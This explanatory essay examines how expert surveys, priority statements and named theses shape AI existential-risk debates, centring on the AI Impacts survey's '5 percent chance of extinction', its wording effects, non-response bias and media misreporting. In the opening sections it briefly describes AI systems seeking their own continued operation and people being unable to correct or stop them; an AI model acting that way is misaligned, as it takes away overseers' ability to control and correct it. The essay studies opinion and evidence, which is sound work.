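# How expert surveys and named theses influence opinion and coordination in AI risk debates

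## What expert surveys, priority statements and named theses are

Expert surveys, priority statements and named theses give people something short to quote when they argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. In an expert survey, researchers send a questionnaire to a defined group of specialists and publish the pooled answers. The best-known example on AI risk is the 2023 survey of AI researchers that produced the often-repeated "5 percent chance of extinction". A priority statement is a claim about how important a risk is, usually by comparison with other risks. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, for example, ranks the danger of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A named thesis is a contested claim that people cite, defend and attack by a short, fixed name. One example is "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems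 with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation.

Survey questions and priority statements are operationalised claims, worded precisely enough for people to agree, disagree or put a number on them. Named theses often lack this precision. For example, two people can both invoke instrumental convergence while one means a weak tendency and the other something close to a law. A list of signatures also doesn't show how many people declined to sign. Surveys have a known number of invitees, but they are open to non-response bias because people who answer may hold different opinions from those who don't.

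People use these surveys, statements and theses in a dispute about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Many leading AI companies say they want to build superintelligence, meaning systems that far outperform all humans at nearly every cognitive task. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists its supporters' concerns, which range from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security risks and extinction. The argument for worry is roughly that such systems will exist, they may end up with goals their makers did not intend, people may be unable to correct or stop them, and the loss would then be permanent. Some sceptics doubt that AI will become so capable soon, some expect ordinary engineering and institutions to keep it in check, and others think that talk of extinction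 draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

People turn to expert opinion in large part because no past case would settle the matter. But the people they might defer to also disagree. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought together specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts in tournaments) to explain their estimates to each other. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI. Both groups had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

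### Five ways to change minds or conduct

If argument had so little effect there, a published number or a list of names may have no more effect. Still, either could work in at least five ways, which need different tests.

Expert opinion could serve as evidence, since specialists may know things that a reader does not. Deference, which means adopting a conclusion because of who holds it and without checking the reasoning, can then be sensible. Psychologists have studied how people respond to expert opinion mostly on climate change. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people and told some of them that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Those people's estimates of the scientific consensus became more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations. Their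 own beliefs about climate change rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and their worry by about 0.05 (with a margin of error that includes zero), while their support for public action did not directly rise. A middling guess about an unprecedented event is weaker evidence than near-unanimity in a mature science, so it deserves less weight.

Anchoring is the pull that a first number exerts on later estimates, even when the person estimating has no reason to think the number informative. Someone who has just read "5 percent" may settle on 3 or 8 percent, while someone who had read "one in a million" would give a far lower figure. A reader commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the public summary of a forecasting tournament, saw anchoring in the finding that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds than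 when asked for a percentage. This may just as well be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a change in the question's wording or format, because the example figures and the format may have changed together. Either way, people whose answers depend so heavily on the form of the question did not have a firm number in mind beforehand.

A publication can also change second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. These are often wrong. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many members of a group misjudge what most of the group privately thinks. Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) reports that in 1972, 15 percent of white American respondents favoured racial segregation, but 72 percent believed that most white people in their area favoured it. College students similarly tend to think they are less comfortable with campus drinking than the average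 student is, which cannot be true of students in general. Some men's attitudes to drinking shift over a semester towards the norm they imagined.

A survey can correct such an error or create one. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, people who read that scientists largely agreed raised their average estimate of the agreement from about 79 to 92 percent. People who read, wrongly, that agreement was fairly low cut their estimate by about as much, from 79 to 67 percent.

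Common knowledge is a stronger condition than accurate second-order belief. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This matters for what Chwe calls coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part in something only if others do too. Chwe gives the example of an e-mail sent by blind or open carbon copy. Both reach the same people, but only the open copy lets each recipient see who else received it, which matters if the message is a party invitation. The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its statement that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts share the concern. The Future of Life Institute used the same phrase about its own statement.

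The fifth route is attention, which can shift without anyone changing their opinion. A questionnaire that asks for the probability of extinction makes respondents think about extinction, and the topic later appears in headlines, whatever the answers are. A comparison with nuclear war prompts readers to think about treaties and inspections, whereas a comparison with social media would have led them to think about teenagers and advertising. A named thesis shifts attention more slowly. Once a claim has a name, people can assign it in a course, object to it in a sentence and organise a literature around it, and they spend less time on rival questions that nobody has named.

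### A worked example of common knowledge

Accurate second-order belief is easy to confuse with common knowledge, but a small model distinguishes them. The model starts from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), which defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob and the second as a lone troublemaker. Granovetter concluded that one cannot safely infer people's dispositions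 from what a group ends up doing, and this applies to silence as well as to riots.

Suppose that 36 of 100 AI researchers are privately worried about existential risk, and that the other 64 are not and will say nothing regardless. Each worried researcher will speak out only if they believe at least 30 percent of the group share the worry. They all guess that 15 percent do, so all 36 keep quiet, and everyone takes their silence as confirmation of that guess.

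Suppose someone now writes to each of the 100 separately and gives the true figure. If a worried researcher cares only about how many colleagues agree with her, the letter is enough to make her speak, because she learns that 36 percent share her worry and her threshold is 30. The other 35 speak too, although none of them knows that anyone else received a letter, so common knowledge isn't needed in this case.

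Granovetter's thresholds, however, count people who act. That is probably closer to what matters to a researcher who fears for her reputation, since silent sympathisers do not protect her. If she will instead speak only when she expects at least 30 of the 100, herself included, to speak, the private letter fails. She knows that 36 people are worried, but as far as she can tell, the other 35 still guess 15 percent and will stay silent, so she expects to be the only one speaking. Each of the others reasons the same way. A second private letter, telling her that her colleagues received the first, does not help either. She now knows that they know the figure, but she supposes that they still expect silence. Each further private letter adds another level to what she knows about her colleagues' knowledge, but still gives her no reason to expect them to speak.

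Publishing the figure where all 100 can see each other reading it removes the difficulty. Each of the 36 then knows the number, knows that the others know it, and so on. If each expects the other 35 to speak, all 36 will speak, which is more than 30, and their expectation will be correct.

An expectation of silence also proves correct. Granovetter wrote the process as r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the proportion acting at time t and F(x) is the proportion of people whose threshold is x or lower. If the 64 never speak at any level, F in this group is 0 for any x below 0.30 and 0.36 from there up to 1. The process therefore has two resting points, r = 0 and r = 0.36, and a group that starts at 0 stays there. Publication makes it reasonable for the 36 to speak together but doesn't make them do it. At least 30 of them still have to speak at the same moment, and a joint statement suits this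 better than a survey because its signatures all appear at once. If seven of the 36 hold back, the other 29 fall short of the threshold and would each rather have kept quiet. If the published figure had been 29 percent, publication would have made the silence more secure.

In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose that people mostly notice that an event was public and take the endless layers of "she knows that I know" as given, rather than reasoning through them. In one of their studies, participants watched videos in which, for example, two security guards saw a coffee spill, either in plain view of each other or each from a hiding place. The experimenters then asked whether it was justified to credit the guards with a belief about each other's beliefs nested 18 levels deep. When the event was public,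 89.5 percent of participants agreed, compared with 17.5 percent when it was private. The second figure should have been zero. Some people evidently treat what they know in private as though everyone knew it, so a few of the 36 researchers might mistakenly speak after the private letter.

Common knowledge can also form without publication. In an earlier paper that combined thresholds with common knowledge, Chwe modelled people communicating through a social network. He found that cliques, groups in which everybody is linked to everybody else, can form the common knowledge needed for collective action, and concluded that the classic bandwagon models make collective action look more fragile than it is. If the worried members of a laboratory all talk to one another, they may not need a survey to create common knowledge of their concern.

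### What counts as evidence of an effect

Describing how a survey or a slogan could change minds does not show that it did. Evidence of such an effect comes in four grades, and the lowest grade is the easiest to find.

Citation counts measure attention. Macy and Evtushenko say Granovetter's article has been cited more than 5,000 times, which is good evidence that people found it worth mentioning but no evidence that they agreed with it or that it changed their thinking. Macy and Evtushenko themselves cite the article while revising its model. Citations are an even worse measure of support for a contested thesis about AI, since its critics have to cite it to attack it.

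A correlation shows that two things go together, for instance that people who think experts are worried tend to be worried themselves, but the influence could run either way or come from a third source. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) criticized research on student drinking because many researchers had inferred peer influence from correlations and few had tested causation. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024) show in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* that even strong correlations can mislead. In a sample of 699 Polish adults, the share of medical scientists whom people believed to consider COVID-19 vaccines safe correlated at 0.69 with their own belief that the vaccines worked and at 0.65 with support for vaccination policies, which are very strong correlations for survey research. When Czarnek and Kossowska told people about the scientific consensus in two experiments, perceived consensus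 rose, and in one experiment it was still higher a week later, but attitudes and intentions did not change significantly. Trust in scientists, which correlated at about 0.7 with both perceived consensus and belief in the vaccines, may explain much of the original pattern.

In a before-and-after measure, researchers ask the same people the same question twice, with a talk, a debate or a message in between. This can show that individuals changed their answers, which a correlation cannot. On its own, it cannot show what caused the change, because people also react to being asked, to the passage of a week, or to what they think the organisers want to hear. For *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* (2021), Landrum, Davis and colleagues questioned 956 Americans about medicinal cannabis. About a week later, they showed most of them one of three messages and questioned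 them again. Two messages reported scientific support for cannabis as a treatment for chronic pain, one citing 97 percent of scientists and the other "substantial evidence". The third, a control, only mentioned continuing research. Belief that cannabis works fell in all three groups. Without the control group, it would have looked as if telling people about a consensus turned them against it. The researchers also gave the messages to 610 people who had not answered the first questionnaire. The 97 percent message changed attitudes more than the "substantial evidence" message only among these newcomers.

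A randomised experiment deals with this by letting chance decide who sees the message. If the groups are large enough, they should differ in nothing else that matters, so a difference in their later answers is an effect of the message. This is the best of the four methods for showing cause, and the Polish and 27-country results above are stronger evidence than any number of correlations. But experimenters usually measure what people say within minutes, not what they do a year later. When a result isn't significant, there may still be an effect too small for the sample to detect. The usual format is also poorly suited to studying common knowledge, because a participant who reads a message alone at a screen is like the researcher with the private letter. To test the effect of publicity, an experimenter would have to inform some groups in the open and others one member at a time, and compare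 whole groups.

For AI risk, the most important difference is that the participants in the vaccine, cannabis and climate experiments were members of the public. An AI researcher has more knowledge of her own to weigh against a survey figure, so the figure should change her mind less than it changed theirs. She also has more to lose by speaking up in front of colleagues, so what they are known to think should matter more to her.

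## The survey of AI authors and its 5 percent figure

The "5 percent chance of extinction" comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four rounds and kept the questions nearly the same so the years could be compared. The 2023 round made the headlines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports it together with the 2022 round. The paper appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

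### Who answered

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading venues and whose email addresses it can find. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts invited about 4,271 researchers to take its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and 738 (17 percent) answered. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues added three more conferences and a journal. They wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15 percent of the working addresses) answered at least one question.

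The results of the 2024 round took much longer. Grace was still promising them in October 2025, and they came out in September 2026, about 21 months after AI Impacts collected the answers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10 percent. It analysed 1,580 of these answers after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction had risen to 10 percent.

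The organisers tried to get answers from people with no particular interest in the subject. In 2023 they first tested payment on two random groups of 1,003 researchers, offering $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50, or a donation of the same value, for about 16 minutes' work. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but it included some of the authors' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could have found out more.

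The software gave each person only a random selection of the questions and, on many topics, one of several wordings at random. This is why the best-known extinction question has 1,321 answers, although 2,778 people took the survey. Skipped questions explain little of the gap, since on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it.

### The extinction questions

The subject came up twice in the survey. In one question, which went to everybody, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outdo people at every task, will exist at some point. They then had to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

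Near the end of the survey, each person also got one of three direct questions. In the general version, respondents estimated how likely it was that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity or leave it without power in a comparably lasting and serious way. The loss-of-control version was about the same catastrophe resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added a time limit to the general one. The medians and means below are from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the other columns are from Grace and colleagues.

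| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Three of the four medians are 5 percent, so "the 5 percent figure" could refer to any of them. Each means that at least half of the respondents gave 5 percent or more. The figure covers both human extinction and people surviving without power over their future, and Grace concedes that nobody knows how respondents divided the probability between the two. She suspects that the share for literal extinction is low, because some respondents wrote in other catastrophes and AI researchers she hears from often worry more about those.

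The median estimate for an AI catastrophe through loss of control was twice the median for AI catastrophes of all kinds, even though the first is included in the second and so cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The same pattern appeared in 2022, when the two versions received 162 and 149 answers. AI Impacts suggested then that the cause might be noise or the representativeness heuristic, a habit of finding a more specific story more probable because it is easier to picture. The later survey received four times as many answers to one version and nearly nine times as many to the other, which makes noise a less convincing explanation.

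The question about long-run outcomes has the lowest mean, even though it is the only one that assumes high-level machine intelligence exists, which ought to make disaster more likely. Perhaps this is because the five outcomes had to add up to 100 percent. Someone who would write 30 percent in a single blank may give a lower number when there are four other blanks to fill.

### Why the mean is three times the median

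Suppose eleven researchers answer the general version with 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 75 percent. The median is the middle answer, 5 percent. The mean is the sum, 179, divided by 11, which is 16.3 percent. The two highest answers account for 125 of the 179 points. If both had been 20 percent instead, the mean would fall to 8.5 percent and the median would still be 5 percent.

These invented answers are close to the real pattern. Five of the eleven, or 45 percent, are at 10 percent or above, compared with 47 percent in the survey. The median is the middle researcher's answer, and it stays the same however high the answers above it are. The mean depends on the size of every answer, so a few very high ones can raise it a lot. People can therefore play the risk down by quoting the median or play it up by quoting the mean, without misreporting anything.

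The median also moves in jumps because people answer in round numbers, and hardly anyone writes 7 percent. If the researcher who said 2 percent changes her answer to 10, the median of the eleven doubles from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rises only from 16.3 to 17. Something similar seems to have happened between 2023 and 2024, when the median of the general version doubled but its mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, the share of researchers who gave at least 10 percent rose from about 47 to 51 percent. Fewer people responded in 2024, so part of this modest rise may come from a change in who answered.

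The answers vary widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the answers in the 2024 round were at 1 percent or below and a quarter were at 25 percent or above. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That slightly overstates the disagreement, since three quarters of the answers were at 1 percent or more, which is already a high probability for the end of human power. But saying that "researchers think there is a 5 percent chance" wrongly suggests that they share an estimate.

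### How far the wording moves the answers

Wording had its largest effect on the survey's forecast dates. AI Impacts asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, defining it as the point where "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. In 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. In 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098.

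Grace and her colleagues say they don't know why the question about occupations drew later dates than the question about tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is so hard to automate probably led people to give later dates.

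The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance, and the other half gave the probability for set years. For high-level machine intelligence, the even chance was 17 years away when people named years and 34 when they named probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers and found a wider gap for full automation. The median respondent who named years put the even chance 70 years away, while the median respondent who named probabilities gave only a 10 percent chance within 50 years. He recommends pooling the forecasts for tasks and occupations, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. He also found that people had reported the earlier, task-based date far more widely than the later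 one.

In October 2025, Grace answered the survey's critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which treats the extinction result as robust because four different questions gave similar medians. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the wording of any one question. But all four questions asked for a percentage, so their agreement can't show whether asking for percentages affected the answers.

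There is reason to suspect that the answer format affected the 5 percent figure. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) describes an experiment on the public by that institute, which also ran the forecasting tournament of Karger and colleagues. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some unlikely events such as a death by lightning. Connacher Murphy, who works at the institute, replied to Bouchard that this is a problem of measuring very low probabilities and should not be confused with framing in general. If he is right, the problem affects the AI researchers' answers only if their real estimates are very low, as the critics suspect.

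Grace gives several reasons to think that researchers who write 5 percent mean roughly 5 percent. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Many respondents wrote 10 or 50 percent, and it would be strange if they also meant a minute chance. But both arguments would apply equally to the public in the institute's experiment. They too could have written 0 or 1, yet at least half wrote 5 or more, while similar people given a different answer format answered with a number close to zero.

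Her better point is that nobody knows which of the public's two estimates is more accurate. A reminder about lightning may lower an estimate, just as a blank followed by a percent sign may raise it, so the experiment doesn't show that people really believed the tiny estimate. Grace and her colleagues allow that researchers may be open to the same effect, though they expect quantitative training to weaken it.

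### Loaded questions and interested funders

Soon after the preprint appeared, several researchers objected to the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them were written from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume the existence of machines that not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, and that such speculation draws attention away from more urgent problems.

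Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the question on long-run outcomes, but the three direct questions contain no such assumption and received higher answers. Van Erven is right that the general version names no mechanism. Still, vagueness does not seem to have inflated the numbers, because the loss-of-control version, which does name a broad mechanism, received the highest answers. Grace adds that half of the respondents read about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before extinction was mentioned, even as an example. The questionnaire also did not leave respondents uniformly alarmed. In 2024, Portfolio reports, 34 percent said faster AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 34 percent said slower progress would.

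Dietterich also objected that the survey focuses on how much to worry, when he wanted careful analysis of particular risks and policies to reduce them. Rewording the questions would not meet this objection, because it is about what people pay attention to, not how they answer. Grace replied at the time that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that this need not exclude work on other things. That is reasonable, but a number is easier to repeat than a risk analysis, and it may draw attention away from such analysis even if nobody intends that.

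Critics object that Open Philanthropy and other funders of AI Impacts belong to or support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has made AI risk one of its priorities. Grace replies that she has little reason to please anyone because she has found it easy to raise money for this kind of work. Much of the money also goes to respondents, and she writes that it would be peculiar to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias out of obligation to donors.

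This is a good answer to the suggestion of deliberate distortion, but a subtler influence is harder to rule out, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to fund or run a survey that asks about it. The organisers did, however, preregister the 2023 analysis and publish the questions and anonymised answers. Anyone who thinks they tilted the results can check, as Adamczewski did for the dates.

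### The researchers who did not answer

In 2023, 15 percent of the people with working addresses replied. That is ordinary for a survey of this size, and Grace cites an analysis that would predict a response rate of about 10 percent for an invitation list this long. Non-response bias could still be strong enough to move the median.

Non-response could plausibly have raised the median from 2 or 3 percent to 5, but it is hard to see how it could have produced the concern on its own. In 2023, 42 percent of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome below 5 percent. If 52 percent of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5 percent. A ten-point difference between people who answer surveys and people who ignore them would not be unusual. Lowering the median to 0 would require a much larger difference. In 2022, a quarter of respondents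 answered 0 percent, and some 55 percent of non-respondents would have had to give that answer for the overall median to be 0.

The organisers' information about the majority who did not respond is mostly demographic. They looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her own invitation and guessed in Scientific American that the survey would attract junior people with less e-mail to deal with. She was right that junior people were more likely to reply, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average. However, highly cited respondents held similar opinions to the rest. Fifty-nine percent of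 them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. Among respondents with 20 or more years in their field, the figure was 48 percent.

Mitchell also objected that the survey leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. The survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies too, because they now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Both gaps limit the population the figure describes, and a higher response rate would not fix them.

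Demographic data provide little evidence about why people took part. Most critics suspect that those who already worried about AI were keener to do so. Grace thinks this probably happens, but on a small scale. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and most people whose job is to reduce existential risk would presumably choose that answer. A few sceptics certainly do stay away, including Dietterich. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

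In her strongest reply, Grace looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The questionnaire illustrated these answers with "It has come up in conversation a few times" and "I can't remember thinking about this". These people are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents.

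Excluding everyone with even a moderate interest in the subject leaves the 5 percent figure unchanged, which answers the charge that activists produced it. This also somewhat reduces the concern that the absence of committed sceptics skewed the figure, since most of them would have belonged to the group that had thought a lot about the subject.

The respondents whose answers are the evidence against bias in the survey are also the ones with the least to offer as experts. A researcher who can't remember thinking about a question has no considered estimate and produces a number on the spot. The American public also gave 5 percent when the institute asked for the percentage chance of extinction from any cause. The match could be a coincidence, since the questions differ. It could also mean that 5 percent is roughly what educated people write when asked for the percentage chance of a disaster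 they consider unlikely and have never thought about. Grace's comparison doesn't rule this out. A conventional answer would explain at least as well as a careful one why the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between the last two rounds.

Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9 percent for extinction or disempowerment. They were also somewhat more likely to put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent, apparently by 41 percent to 34. (The paper's table has 71 percent instead of 41, but that is impossible for a group whose median was 5 percent, so two entries were probably swapped.) The higher median suggests that the 5 percent figure isn't only a product of the answer format, since one might expect such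 an effect to shrink as people learned more. But worry also leads people to think about a subject, as Grace and her colleagues note, so the difference may reflect who becomes interested rather than how thinking changes an estimate. Separating the two would require following the same researchers for years. AI Impacts contacted its 2016 respondents again in 2022 for a panel that could allow such comparisons.

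### Whether researchers can forecast this at all

Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before they answer, and nobody asks them to defend their numbers. Grace doesn't dispute this. She lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions as a serious weakness of the survey, and says the results call for more dedicated analysis and shouldn't lead people to act on the exact figures.

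AI researchers have a track record of forecasting the pace of AI progress, but not catastrophes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, though they still did better than superforecasters and the general public. This is some reason to take researchers seriously on how capable AI will become, and to suspect that their dates are too late. It is much weaker evidence that they can predict what would follow, because someone can be right about when very capable machines will arrive without knowing whether people will manage to control them.

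Other surveys have produced different numbers. Grace and her colleagues report that a similar group of machine-learning researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2 percent in 2019. In a tournament run by Karger and colleagues, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. The questions differed, and extinction by 2100 is a narrower outcome than extinction or disempowerment at any time. Even so, averaging researchers' estimates will not show whether the risk is nearer to half a percent or to 10 percent.

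Grace defends the guesses on two other grounds. First, she argues that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology or speed it up, and she would rather use the guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of a few officials. Second, she says the survey refutes the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk.

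That second argument requires much less of the data than a median does. In 2023 about 1,560 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5 percent or more. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thinks the chance is zero, those respondents are 8 percent of all the authors AI Impacts could reach. Non-response therefore doesn't undermine the argument, and neither does the gap between mean and median. The only remaining objection is that respondents who wrote "5 percent" may have meant something far smaller, which AI Impacts could test by giving half of its next respondents a "1 in X" blank to fill in.

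## How the 5 percent figure was used

In 2016, years before the 5 percent figure became well known, the median researcher surveyed gave an "extremely bad" long-run outcome a 5 percent chance, as in later rounds. Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research, counted 137 news stories about the paper on the 2016 round and ranked it the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to the *Media* page of Katja Grace's website. But the 2017 headlines on that page are about dates and jobs, such as New Scientist's "AI will be able to beat us at everything by 2060, say experts". None gives a probability of extinction, and neither does the paper's abstract.

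### The headlines of January 2024

The 2023 round had a different reception. AI Impacts has kept a list of works that cite it since 2016, and nine articles on the list cover the 2023 survey. Six of the nine headlines are about extinction, and five of those include the number. Business Insider's headline made the result sound like good news with the phrase "only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct", while New Scientist's was "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". IT Brew (2024) jokingly opened with "Phew", then asked whether 5 percent was good or bad. The answer depends on what readers compare it with, since a 5 percent chance is small for rain but enormous for a plane crash.

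Nature Briefing, a newsletter from the journal *Nature*, ran the headline "There's a 5% risk that AI will wipe out humanity" without attributing the figure to scientists. The wording makes the middle of a very wide range of guesses look like a measurement.

The articles themselves contain other errors. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* attributed "a 5% chance" to a majority of researchers, but 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5 percent, and many gave much higher figures. IT Brew called 5 percent the "average estimate", which most readers would take to be the mean, but the mean was 16.2 percent. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* described a 5 percent chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but researchers whose question mentioned loss of control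 gave a median of 10 percent.

Some of these slips make the result sound worse than it was and others make it sound milder, so shortening probably explains more of them than a taste for alarming news does. All five headlines that give the number omit the part of the question about people surviving without power over their future. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace warns that the shorthand "risk of extinction" can mislead, perhaps because "extinction" makes people think of different causes than "disempowerment" would. A 2025 headline from The Times, which she lists among articles that feature her or her work, also omits the probability: "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity". A median of 5 percent instead means that most of the researchers expect humanity to avoid this.

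### The New York Times essay

The best-known use of the 2022 round came in March 2023. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked New York Times readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10 percent chance that it will crash and kill everyone. They then described a survey of over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". They wrote that half of these people saw at least a 10 percent chance that future AI systems would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless. Stuff (2023), a South African technology site, repeated their sentence almost in full the next month.

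Of the 738 people who took the survey, only 149 answered the general version, about "future AI advances", and their median was 5 percent. Another 162 answered the version about "human inability to control" AI, and their median was 10 percent. The essay combines the first version's wording with the second version's result. Harris had used the correct wording in an earlier talk, in which he spoke of extinction "from our inability to control AI", as quoted in BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*. Half of the 162 respondents is 81 researchers, but a reader of the essay would assume at least 350.

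The survey assigned questions at random, so the 162 are a fair sample of the 738, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The question about long-run outcomes gave nearly the same result, with 48 percent putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that the medians of the two versions may differ only because the middle respondent was close to the divide between answering 5 percent and 10 percent. If so, nearly half of the researchers gave at least 10 percent whichever version they saw, and the mix-up barely affects the essay's claim.

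The description of the respondents is a bigger problem. Many of the conference authors AI Impacts invited had never worked for a leading AI company, and the comparison with engineers gives them an authority they don't have. An aircraft engineer who estimates a 10 percent chance of a crash has worked on that plane and can draw on test results and crash records. Someone who wrote a machine-learning paper may have had nothing to do with the most capable systems, and there are no records of past AI catastrophes. The comparison is fair in one respect, since people don't need a precise number to refuse to board and would refuse even at 1 percent.

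### What the UK government took from the survey

AI Impacts' list also includes *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit it hosted in 2023. *Frontier AI* uses the survey only for a forecast of timing, stating that in some surveys of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a greater than 10 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035. A footnote lists three surveys, including the 2016 and 2022 rounds, and adds that critics had objected to the 2022 round's 17 percent response rate.

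The paper does not cite the extinction figure in its discussion of loss of control, where it would have been most relevant. The government wrote there that many experts think the likelihood is very low and that many others are concerned. As evidence of concern, it cited warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the Center for AI Safety's statement. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) gives survey estimates for when human-level AI will arrive, and warns about small samples, poor design and selection bias. But it cites no survey estimates in its discussion of existential risk, which concludes that there is too little evidence to rule the risk out.

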